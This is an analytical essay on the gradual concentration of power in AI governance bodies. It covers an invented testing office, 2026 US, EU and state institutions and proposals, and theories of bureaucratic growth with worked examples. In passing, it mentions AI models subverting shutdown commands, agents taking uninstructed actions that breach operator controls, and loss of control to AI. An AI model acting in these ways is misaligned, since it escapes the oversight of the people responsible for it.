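# Gradual concentration of administrative power as a risk in the design of AI governance institutions

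## What gradual concentration of administrative power is, and which AI bodies it concerns

Gradual concentration of administrative power is the build-up of control in an administrative body through many small steps, none of which was a decision to give it that control. An administrative body is an office, agency, commission or international secretariat that applies rules and fills in their details under powers that others have given it. Legislatures create such bodies because they cannot inspect every aircraft or read every drug trial. Governments are now setting up offices to test and supervise powerful AI models for the same reason. The risk is that a body with a good purpose ends up with control that the people under it find hard to contest or undo.

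A hypothetical country opens a Model Testing Office with forty staff. Developers may submit their AI models for testing, and the Office publishes the results. In the third year, a developer hides the theft of a model for five months, so parliament requires all developers to report security breaches to the Office. In the fifth year, a company releases a model that had failed two of the Office's biosecurity tests, so parliament gives the Office a veto over releases. In the seventh year, a model already on the market helps criminals shut down a payment network over a weekend, when no judge is available to order the model offline. Parliament then gives the Office an emergency power to suspend any model for ninety days without a hearing, and to renew the suspension. Each step responds to a real failure, and most legislators would defend their vote on each. But they never voted on whether one office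 should decide which AI models the country may use. By the tenth year the Office does decide this, and parliament could not easily give the job to anyone else, because the Office holds the only test records and employs most of the people who can interpret them.

### Six powers and four measures

"Administrative power" is too coarse a term to measure, so it helps to divide it into six powers. A body may collect information by demanding documents, inspecting premises or running tests. It may make rules, which often means defining a term that the legislature left open, such as which models are dangerous enough to cover. It may approve actions in advance, as in pre-deployment approval for AI, where a developer may not release a model until an authority has cleared it. It may judge whether somebody broke a rule, and it may punish those who did. It may also appoint people, including its own staff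 and advisers and the private auditors it licenses to carry out inspections. The invented Office at first collected information only from developers who came to it willingly. By the end, it could compel developers to provide information and had gained powers of approval and suspension.

How concentrated this power is depends on four things, which do not always move together.

Scope is the number of these powers that a body holds and the range of firms, models and activities over which it holds them. Discretion is the range of choices the body may make without anyone else's consent. A pension office can have very wide scope but almost no discretion, because a statute fixes every payment. A five-person panel that decides which models count as high-risk has narrow scope but wide discretion.

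A body is insulated from outside control to the extent that courts, legislators, ministers and the public have difficulty checking what it does. It can be insulated from some of them and not others. Removal protection is a legal rule that lets a president or minister dismiss the head of a body only for stated misconduct. The dispute in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a US Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission, is over this protection, which shields an agency from the president but leaves the courts' authority over it unchanged. Secrecy has roughly the opposite effect, since the president can see a classified decision but nearly everyone else cannot.

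Difficulty of reversal means how hard it would be to take the power back. The difficulty is partly legal. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but repealing a statute takes legislative majorities, and the members of a treaty need one another's agreement. The difficulty is also practical. The invented Office held the records and the expertise, and a whole industry had arranged its release schedules around the Office's calendar.

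No standard scale combines the four dimensions. If one body exceeds another on all four, its power is more concentrated. If each body is higher on some, the weight given to each dimension has to be argued. The extreme case is domination, meaning power over others that they can neither contest nor remove by lawful means. Wide scope and discretion alone do not amount to domination, because a regulator with both can still lose in court or lose its budget.

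Coups, the market power of AI companies and loss of control to AI systems are distinct dangers that overlap with this one. A coup is sudden and unlawful, whereas every step of a gradual concentration can be lawful and public. The two overlap in executive takeover, in which a head of government uses an administrative body's powers for his or her own ends. The more power the body has already gathered, the more the head of government gains. The market power of AI companies is private power over prices and over who gets access to a model. It affects administration mainly through capture, in which the firms that a regulator oversees come to control it in practice. Loss of control to AI systems is a scenario in which no human institution commands the systems. Under administrative concentration people remain in charge, and the concern is which people hold power and who can stop them. Fear of losing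 control to AI is the main reason people propose a very strong AI authority, so those who think that outcome likely will tolerate more concentration than those who do not.

### The American voluntary programme

The US federal government has no body that can approve or forbid an AI model as such. It has several executive branch offices, most of them new or newly renamed. Their most developed task comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the White House changed course after Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software.

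The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security sixty days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The same departments also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. It lets a developer ask whether a model is covered, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose those partners together. This provision has drawn less notice than the 30-day access period, but it gives officials a say in which companies get commercially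 valuable early access to a powerful model.

The disclaimer, in section 3(c), is that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models. The clause governs only how officials may read that section, so it would not stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and a later president could replace the whole order. It is unclear how far the White House had already retreated by June, because reports differ on the draft it scrapped in May. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described that draft as a plan for 90 days of mandatory testing, while The Washington Times (2026) described the draft's review as voluntary.

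Of the four measures, the programme scores low on scope, because it covers only cyber capabilities and developers can choose not to take part. It scores higher on discretion and insulation. The tests are secret, one official sets the threshold, and section 5(c) says the order creates no right enforceable in court, a routine clause in executive orders. A developer who thinks a designation is mistaken therefore cannot sue under the order. A mistaken designation does little harm while participation is voluntary, but the secrecy, the official's discretion and the lack of a right to sue would matter a great deal if Congress made the review compulsory and kept the design.

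That possibility is realistic. The law firm alert Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form and found "significant institutional architecture" in its benchmarks and review window. Some members of Congress already want a compulsory version, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists proposed legislation that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The same analysis points out a weakness of the older arrangement, under which Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the government's standards institute access to their major new models. Those agreements did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public transparency about the tests.

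### A testing centre with three names

The standards institute is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its testing office began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that its primary role stayed more or less the same. The present name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives the new term the same meaning as the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the change widens nobody's jurisdiction. The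 order also asks for draft legislation on whether a new definition should expand the old one. Changing a definition is one of the easier ways to widen an agency's scope, so this one deserves watching.

NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons, assessments of foreign systems, and help with voluntary standards. Of the six powers, CAISSI has only the power to gather information by consent and to help write nonbinding rules.

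Control over even a body this weak can shift. In November 2026 an Associated Press report, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, said that CAISSI received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's allocation, had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that findings might be muted to please industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring prominence and money. If the former officials are right, the centre became less insulated from the White House without any change in its legal powers, which is a reason to look beyond an agency's founding text when measuring its insulation.

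CAISSI also helped write ten voluntary practices that may become a first step toward binding rules. NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued them on 16 October 2026. They are for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. The practices cover five stages, including reporting, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. It is now up to a different body whether reporting should become a legal duty.

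### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the president described its task as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the country in the lead. The force reports to the president and the White House chief of staff.

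The fullest press account of the Force's charter, Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, names three vice chairs: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, and the director of the federal personnel office. The vice president and the defence secretary are members. The Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. It must also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. The invented Office began to gain power with the same reporting duty, but here the duty is so far only a topic for the Force's report.

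A 120-day limit resembles a sunset clause, which ends a power or body on a set date unless someone renews it. The charter leaves room for renewal, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* noted that the White House could extend the work or transfer it elsewhere. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her complaint is that the Force is weak, but the missing authorisation also affects how far Congress can control it, because Congress never set terms that it could later enforce.

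The Force itself has no power to approve, judge or punish, but its members do in their other jobs, and new offices are being linked to it. The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026, and one of its six functions is to act as the department's principal point of contact with Clayton's group. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges or settle. This does not give Clayton command of a prosecution, but counting each body's powers separately would understate how much a single chain of command can see and perhaps influence.

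### The regulator that Sanders and Casar propose

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a far stronger design in September 2026. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that break the prohibitions would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that advanced systems would need federal approval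 before deployment.

Much of the agency's discretion would depend on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors' own materials word in different ways. In the summary, a system qualifies if it can match or exceed human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted, describes a system that exceeds human performance across "most domains". The first wording might cover systems already on sale in 2026, while the second would cover fewer systems. The choice of wording would greatly affect the agency's power, because whoever applied the definition would decide which products are lawful and which must be destroyed under supervision. An expert board would advise the agency. The one-page summary lists no expiry date and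 no special route of appeal, though a summary of that length might well omit both.

In September the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. The November elections improved its chances somewhat, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) referred to newly elected Democratic majorities. The sponsors would still have to reintroduce the bill in the Congress that convenes in January 2027, and Trump, who has resisted calls for greater oversight, could veto it.

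### Europe and the American states

The European Commission's AI Office has the most power of the existing European and American bodies that deal with general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to enforce the chapter on these models in the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines, but it cannot require a developer to wait for clearance before releasing a model.

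The AI Act and California's frontier AI law differ in how much discretion they give administrators over their scope. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to fall into the strictest class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission may change that threshold by a delegated act, to which the European Parliament or the Council may object. The delegation lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal, whereas under a sunset clause it would expire unless renewed. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the corresponding definitions every year and sends recommendations to the legislature, which must act before anything changes. The European arrangement adapts faster, but the Californian one requires a visible vote each time the scope widens.

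| Authority | Powers | Who controls it | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, European Commission | Demand information, evaluate models, order restriction or withdrawal; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can review fines | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |
| US voluntary programme, Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber tests; up to 30 days of early access if the developer agrees; no licensing power (section 3(c)) | The NSA director sets the threshold, under the president | Order in force since June 2026; a president can revoke it |
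| CAISSI, US Commerce Department | Unclassified evaluations by agreement; voluntary standards | NIST, whose head is acting director; informal reporting to a White House office, as La Nación reported | No permanent head in November 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinates agencies and recommends policy | The president and his chief of staff; Clayton chairs | Report due in early 2027 |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports; the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation | The governor, for the emergency office; voters elect the attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
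| Illinois, Human Rights Act provisions on AI in employment | The Department of Human Rights handles discrimination complaints and makes rules on notice to workers | The governor appoints the director | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services oversees large developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours; the attorney general can seek penalties | The governor, for the department; voters elect the attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
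| Cabinet-level AI agency, proposed by Sanders and Casar | Approve deployment, monitor systems, supervise removal of capabilities and destruction of systems | The president, through a cabinet secretary | Bill, not law |

No existing authority in the table can veto the release of a general-purpose model in advance. The table's oldest compulsory power over frontier models is less than a year old, and only voluntary testing goes back further. These bodies therefore have little record of growth or restraint to study, and most evidence on how such offices develop has to come from other fields.

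### Three views

People who take the risk seriously disagree about how to respond. Some would keep AI authorities weak or divide their powers among many bodies, arguing that power is hard to abuse when nobody holds it all in one place. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece against the Sanders-Casar plan, grants that advanced AI may be dangerous but objects that the bill would give Washington extraordinary power and invite its political use. Supporters of a strong authority, including Sanders and Casar, answer that uncontrolled AI is a larger and more immediate danger than an agency. Others want a strong authority with written limits on its mandate, duration and methods, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei have each made proposals along those lines. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how often agencies grow without shrinking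 again, how often that growth has ended in domination, and how much harm follows when an authority is too weak to act. It is also disputed whether written limits hold in a crisis or against a head of government who wants them gone, who ends up in command of a strong authority regardless of its founders' intentions, and whether AI removes an old check on power, the need for thousands of officials who can refuse an order.

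## How an administrative body gains power and keeps it

In the invented example, parliament granted every power the Model Testing Office held and never took one back. Social scientists have offered several explanations for why an organization keeps gaining powers and why it doesn't lose them. Most of them were studying ministries, political parties, drug regulators or United Nations agencies, and some of their explanations contradict one another, so it matters which would apply to an office that tests AI models.

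### Knowledge and secrecy

The oldest explanation is that officials come to know more than the people meant to command them. The German sociologist Max Weber, whose main work on the subject appeared in 1921 and 1922, described officials as full-time specialists who follow general rules and keep written files. A minister comes in from outside and leaves after a few years. Weber's "Bureaucracy", reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, describes the political master as a "dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a king, a parliament or the voters.

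Officials then increase their advantage in knowledge by keeping what they know secret. Weber granted that diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but he thought officials defended the "office secret" far beyond those fields. He also thought they resisted parliamentary investigations because a poorly informed parliament is a weak one. He illustrated the result with Frederick the Great, the absolute ruler of Prussia, whose officials ignored his angry decrees against serfdom as the passing ideas of an amateur.

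Its staff's knowledge makes a bureaucracy hard to remove. People depend on services that only trained staff can run, so a new government usually keeps the staff and replaces those at the top. Weber observed that even an occupying army does this. He assumed that the work requires many people with a habit of obedience, which AI may make less true.

Weber did not think any of this settled how powerful officials are. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe his account as an ideal type, a simplified model that no real agency has to match. He left open whether bureaucracy's power was growing in modern states. He also denied that indispensable people are automatically powerful, since slave economies could not have run without slaves, and he had made a similar point to the younger sociologist Robert Michels in a letter of 1906. Rulers can also resist officials. A monarch can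 replace an awkward official with one of the many people waiting for promotion, or set up a council in which experts check one another.

Weber saw private business as an exception to officials' superior knowledge. He thought firms knew their own fields better than officials did, because they bore the losses from their own miscalculations, and that secrets were safer in company books than in public files. An AI authority would probably know more than the legislators who oversee it and less than the developers it oversees. It could therefore be hard for legislators to control and still depend on developers for its facts, which is one way a regulator can be captured.

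### Appointments and agendas

Officials can also influence who takes part in a decision and what they get to decide. Robert Michels belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907 (*Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*, Jacobin, 2024). The party was his main case for the "iron law of oligarchy", the claim that a small group comes to run every large organisation. *Oligarchy*, an extract from his book *Political Parties*, starts with organisations that had tried hard to prevent this. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win office and could not open wage talks until every member had signed a written mandate.

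Rules like these work only in a small group. As an organisation grows, its members can no longer meet in one place or follow every file, so they hand the work to paid officials and settle for summary reports. Those officials then gain power over appointments. In parts of the German party, leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, often without ordinary members noticing. Some leaders wanted a veto over the parliamentary candidates that local branches chose. When young socialists started their own movement, party and union leaders placed it under a committee that gave the young socialists four of its twelve seats.

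Leaders also benefited from controlling the agenda. Experienced deputies knew when to propose a motion, how to word a question so that the vote went their way, and how to keep an awkward subject from coming up. Important questions increasingly went to committees that met in private. A leader who still met resistance could threaten to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian Chamber of Deputies resigned after a dispute with members of their own party over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three.

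If the staff of an AI authority choose the members of its expert panel, draft the panel's questions and decide which private auditors get a licence, outside advice will tend to agree with what the staff already think.

Still, a public agency differs from a party or a union in that a president or minister usually appoints its head, and courts can overrule its staff. Even for parties, Michels conceded that members who cannot do without leaders can at least change them, and that a leader who fears a rival has to stay in touch with the members. Jacobin defended Michels's argument as a tendency in large parties, which is easier to support than an iron law. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied a famous counterexample, an American printers' union in which two organised parties had competed for office for decades. Its members had an alternative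 group of leaders who knew the business, and people who oversee an agency would benefit from having one too.

### Budgets

The economist William Niskanen built a mathematical model of the common suspicion that officials always want a bigger budget. He published it in an article, *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), and then in a book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In the article, he reasoned that salary, power, reputation and patronage all rise with a bureau's total budget, so even a public-spirited official will want a larger one. He also assumed that a bureau offers the legislature a whole year's work for a whole year's budget, rather than selling its output one unit at a time as a shop does, and that the legislature can only accept or reject the package.

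Suppose the invented Office carries out Q evaluations a year. Their total benefit to the country is 100Q − Q²/2, and each costs 60. Each evaluation is worth a little less than the last because the Office tests the riskiest models first. One more evaluation is worth 100 − Q, so the efficient number is 40, where that value equals the cost of 60.

The head of the Office wants a larger budget than that. Parliament does not know what an evaluation costs, and it will accept any package that leaves the country no worse off than it would be with no evaluations. The head therefore looks for the largest output at which the total benefit still covers the total cost. Setting 100Q − Q²/2 equal to 60Q and dividing both sides by Q gives 100 − Q/2 = 60, so Q = 80.

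| | Efficient output | All-or-nothing offer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 40 | 80 |
| Total benefit | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| Total cost | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Net gain to the country | 800 | 0 |
| Value of the last evaluation | 60 | 20 |

The Office's spending has doubled, and the country's gain has fallen to zero because evaluations 41 to 80 cost more than they are worth. Yet an auditor would find no waste, because the Office spends exactly 60 on every evaluation.

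When costs are lower, the Office wastes money in the ordinary sense. At a cost of 40 per evaluation, the same calculation gives 120 evaluations, but parliament places no value on any after the hundredth. The Office would stop at 100, with a budget of 5,000 and necessary costs of only 4,000. Niskanen inferred that new bureaus would watch their costs closely, while older ones, or those facing a rapid rise in demand, would not. In the 1971 book, he concluded that most bureaus are too large and grow too fast.

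The result depends heavily on what parliament knows. Miller and Moe, two political scientists, pointed to the bureau's effective monopoly over information about its true costs. A different bargaining procedure can remove much of this advantage. Suppose the Office must quote a price per evaluation before parliament decides how many to buy. At a price of 60, parliament buys 40, for a budget of 2,400. At 70, it buys 30, and the budget falls to 2,100. The Office cannot cover its costs below 60, so a head who wants the largest budget should quote the true cost, and the country gets the efficient number of evaluations.

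In 1974, the Canadian economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger objected to Niskanen's assumption that officials try to maximize their budgets. They argued that a manager gets little from money that must be spent on required work. The manager benefits from the money left over after the minimum cost of that work, which can pay for extra staff or favourite projects. Friedman, in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, illustrates a similar point with two officials. One has $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. The other has a better job, with $1 million and no duties.

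In the worked example, the leftover money is greatest at 40 evaluations, where the Office can ask for 3,200 and needs only 2,400. An official who cares only about the leftover therefore chooses 40, the efficient output, and keeps the 800. One who also cares about the Office's size chooses an output between 40 and 80. Niskanen accepted this criticism in a 1991 retrospective essay. It removes much of the predicted growth, but officials still have discretion because they can spend the leftover money without anyone else's consent.

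The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials gain much from a larger budget. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he separated what an agency spends on its own staff and offices from what it passes on to claimants, contractors and other public bodies. Senior officials would have to fight for more money to pass on, and would gain little from it. Dunleavy thought they would rather reshape the agency, keeping policy work in a small unit close to ministers and moving routine work elsewhere. On his account, an agency can shrink while its power becomes more concentrated. For example, an agency of sixty people could write the rules for AI testing and license private auditors to carry out the tests, while accounting for very little public spending.

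### Autonomy

In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agency heads care more about autonomy than size. By autonomy he meant having a distinct task, few rivals for it and little interference from politicians. This helps explain why officials often refuse work, which is hard to square with Niskanen's theory. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, kept the Federal Bureau of Investigation out of narcotics cases for years, although they would have brought in money and agents, because he feared that drug money would corrupt his agents and damage the Bureau's reputation. Wilson's advice to an executive who wants autonomy includes looking for tasks that nobody else performs, fighting off organisations that want to take over the executive's existing ones, and being wary of joint ventures.

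The head of an AI authority who followed this advice would leave most chatbots alone. He or she would keep a task that no other office could do, such as classified testing of the most capable models, and would oppose a second testing centre. The authority would remain narrow in scope, but it would be well insulated and very hard to replace.

Wilson's account can fit almost any behaviour, since officials who accept a new task can be described as claiming work no other agency does, and those who refuse one as protecting their core mission. Testing the account requires evidence from before the decision of what officials thought their core mission was. Officials who want autonomy may also fail to get it. CAISSI, the NSA and the Super Intelligence Force all have a part in American AI policy, and none of them controls it alone.

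### One-sided blame

Officials may become stricter even if they do not want more money or autonomy. If a regulator approves a drug that injures people, the victims can be identified, newspapers report on them, and a committee summons the official who signed the approval. If the regulator delays a good drug by two years, some people die who would have lived, but nobody can tell which ones, and many of their families never learn that the drug existed. An official therefore has good reason to ask for one more trial. Each request is defensible, but together they lengthen the review and leave more of the outcome to the reviewers' judgement.

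The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm from this caution in 1973. He studied the American drug law of 1962, passed after the thalidomide disaster, which required companies to show that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The number of new drugs reaching the market each year then fell by more than half. Peltzman estimated that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained by avoiding ineffective ones.

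Other researchers disputed how much of the fall in new drugs the law had caused, since the number also fell in countries without such a law. An agency can also be blamed for acting too slowly. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists drew attention to people waiting for treatment, and in 1988 they protested outside Food and Drug Administration headquarters. The agency opened faster routes to approval, and in 1992 Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers.

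It is hard to say whether officials would be blamed more for allowing a harmful AI model or for delaying a useful one. Developers would object to a delay and have the money to make themselves heard. But the people who would have benefited from a medical discovery made with the delayed model would be as hard to identify as Peltzman's missing patients. The mechanism cannot work as it did for drugs until an AI authority has the power to approve models before deployment, though officials who can order a model off the market face a milder version of the same choice.

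### Missions that widen

Mission creep is the gradual extension of a body's work beyond its original purpose. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) describes an "expansionary dynamic" in bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank. It attributes this growth to officials' ideas about what their job requires, rather than to the self-interest that Niskanen describes. The UN and the European Union trained police in non-Western countries because they believed that better policing would help democracy. But professional police need courts and prisons for the people they arrest, courts need trained lawyers, and lawyers need a legal code. The work therefore expanded from training police to rebuilding a legal system, without requiring anyone to want a bigger organisation.

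An institution can widen its mission by broadening the definition of a term. When the Security Council classed human rights abuses under apartheid as a threat to security, it gave the UN grounds to involve itself in South Africa. After the Cold War, treating such abuses as security threats became routine, and widespread abuses anywhere could justify intervention. Officials who decide what a word covers can also decide what happens to particular people, as staff at the UN refugee agency do when they apply the definition of a refugee.

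Practices can also change through exceptions. Before 1980, the refugee agency insisted that refugees return home only if it was safe and voluntary. According to many commentators, staff then began to weigh that principle against goals such as peace-building, and exceptions slowly became normal. Barnett and Finnemore took this idea of exceptions becoming normal from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Staff turnover contributes to the change because newer officials may not know that anyone once thought the practice dangerous.

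A rival explanation is that powerful states want these expansions and the staff merely carry them out. Barnett and Finnemore accept that this sometimes happens, but object that scholars who assume it have no way to test it. They call for detailed studies of particular organisations to find out how often the staff are responsible, which their own examples do not show. They are more critical of Niskanen's hypothesis that bureaucrats seek to maximise their budgets, calling it "rather battered" and mentioning that many NATO officials opposed the alliance's enlargement. Of the conditions they think make bureaucratic failures worse, a vague mission and weak feedback about results matter most for AI.

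### Why lawmakers cannot agree to undo it

This growth matters more because legislatures often cannot correct it, even when many lawmakers dislike what an agency has done. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, three American scholars of Congress and regulation, explained why in the late 1980s.

In a simple example, AI rules range in strictness from 0 to 10. One chamber of the legislature most prefers 3, the other 7, and the president 5. Each prefers policies closer to its own position, and a new law needs the consent of all three. They compromise on 4 and leave an agency to fill in the details.

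Suppose one legislative chamber wants rules with a strictness of 3, the other wants 7, and both must agree to pass a law. Over several years, the agency's officials tighten the rules from 4 to 5 and then to 6. The first chamber wants to go back to 4, but the second refuses because that would leave the policy three points from what it wants instead of one. Its members may vote to keep the stricter rules even if they disapprove of how the officials introduced them. The same deadlock protects every policy between 3 and 7, because a move in either direction would be worse for one of the chambers. The officials can therefore choose any policy in that range without being overruled by a new law.

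The deadlock ends above 7. If the officials went to 9, both chambers and the president would prefer 6 and could pass a law to get it, so officials who expect this will stop at 7.

A president whose position lies between those of the two chambers does not change the range of policies that are safe from being overturned by new legislation. A president at 9 would extend that range to 9 by vetoing any reduction, unless the chambers had the votes to override the veto. Dismissing the agency's head, however, requires no new law. If the president at 5 can replace the head with somebody who agrees with him, he can bring the policy back from 7 to 5, and the chambers could not jointly undo either policy. If the head is protected from removal, the president cannot do this, and the policy depends on the views of the head already in office.

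The model explains why drift persists, but it does not predict its direction. Officials who sympathised with industry could move the rules from 4 down to 3 just as safely. The model also leaves out ways of controlling an agency without new legislation. Courts can hold officials to the text of the statute, and committees can question them in public. Funding is a stronger control, because most American agencies need new appropriations from both chambers, and the chamber at 3 can withhold its approval. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast concluded that legislators should build controls into an agency's procedures at the start, because once a policy has drifted, one of the parties will usually like the result.

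### Crises

The economic historian Robert Higgs looked at what happens when an emergency interrupts this slow process. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government since the late nineteenth century, he described a ratchet, a pattern in which powers rise in a crisis and afterwards fall back only part of the way. He divided it into five phases:

1. **Normality before the crisis.** Government authority follows its ordinary trend, which may be slow growth.
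2. **Expansion.** A war or depression makes people demand action, and they accept powers that they would refuse in calmer times. Higgs thought governments now turn to orders such as conscription and price controls, because these hide costs that a tax would reveal.
3. **Maturity.** The new powers are in full use, and the agencies that hold them have staff, routines and clients.
4. **Retrenchment.** The emergency ends, some agencies close and some controls lapse.
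5. **Normality after the crisis.** Authority settles above the level it would have reached if the crisis had never happened.

The comparison in the last phase is with the level authority would have reached without the crisis, which is easy to confuse with its level before the crisis. Suppose authority stands at 10 before a crisis, rises to 30 at the height of the crisis and then falls to 16. If ordinary growth would have brought it to 13 over the same years, the ratchet accounts for only 3 of the 6 points gained.

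Part of what remains after a crisis is law. Congress began withholding income tax from most wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and employers still do it. A dormant power can also return, as when Franklin Roosevelt relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to close the banks in 1933. Higgs also gave great weight to beliefs, and argued that people who have lived through economic controls and think they worked find them less alarming the next time.

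Nobody can observe how government would have developed without the crisis, so the size of any ratchet is an estimate, and statistical tests have to account for other causes of growth. Some very large powers do disappear. The Office of Price Administration, which controlled prices and rationing across the American economy during the Second World War, closed in 1947. For the invented Office, the ratchet would depend on what happened after the attack on the payment network. If parliament later repealed the power to renew a suspension but kept the power to impose the initial ninety-day suspension, the retrenchment would be partial.

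### People who depend on a rule

Every lasting rule gives some people a reason to defend it. In an example with rising costs, Niskanen calculated that a bureau's suppliers would receive a surplus of about 3,470 and the public would receive none. If a competitive industry did the work instead, the suppliers would receive 1,250 and the public 5,000. He therefore expected support for keeping the bureau to come mainly from the bureau itself and its suppliers.

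In 1975, the economist Gordon Tullock showed how a rule can keep its defenders after it has stopped making anyone rich. When a city limits the number of taxis, fares rise and the first licence holders profit. They later sell their licences at a price that includes the extra profits buyers expect. The buyers earn only an ordinary return but would lose the whole purchase price if the city lifted the limit, so they can be expected to defend the limit even though they never gained from it.

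Compliance costs could trap an AI industry in the same way. If a rule required developers to maintain a secure testing laboratory costing $20 million, a company might oppose it at first. Once the company had built the laboratory, repeal would mainly help competitors that had not. Private auditors would lose business that the law had guaranteed, and specialised officials would lose their jobs. Some of those who would gain from repeal are companies that do not exist yet and so cannot lobby.

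These coalitions sometimes lose. Most large American airlines opposed deregulation, but Congress passed it in 1978. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes, closed at the end of 1984.

### What would have to be true of an AI authority

Each of these mechanisms depends on particular features of an AI authority, or of the politics around it, that legislators can look for before they create the authority.

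| Mechanism | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and secrecy | Staff hold test results that legislators and independent researchers can neither see nor reproduce |
| Appointments and agendas | Staff select their own advisers and auditors, and decide which questions reach them |
| Budget growth | One office supplies all the evaluations, and the legislature cannot find out what they should cost |
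| Search for autonomy | The head can turn down joint work and keep rival testing centres from opening |
| One-sided blame | An identifiable official clears each release, and the people harmed by delay stay unknown or unorganised |
| Mission creep | The mandate is vague, and results cannot show that the authority is failing |
| Drift | The statute leaves important choices open, and the lawmakers whose consent a correction needs are far apart |
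| Ratchet | A crisis brings new powers that continue unless somebody acts to end them |
| Dependent interests | Companies, auditors or staff have made investments that would lose value if the rule went |

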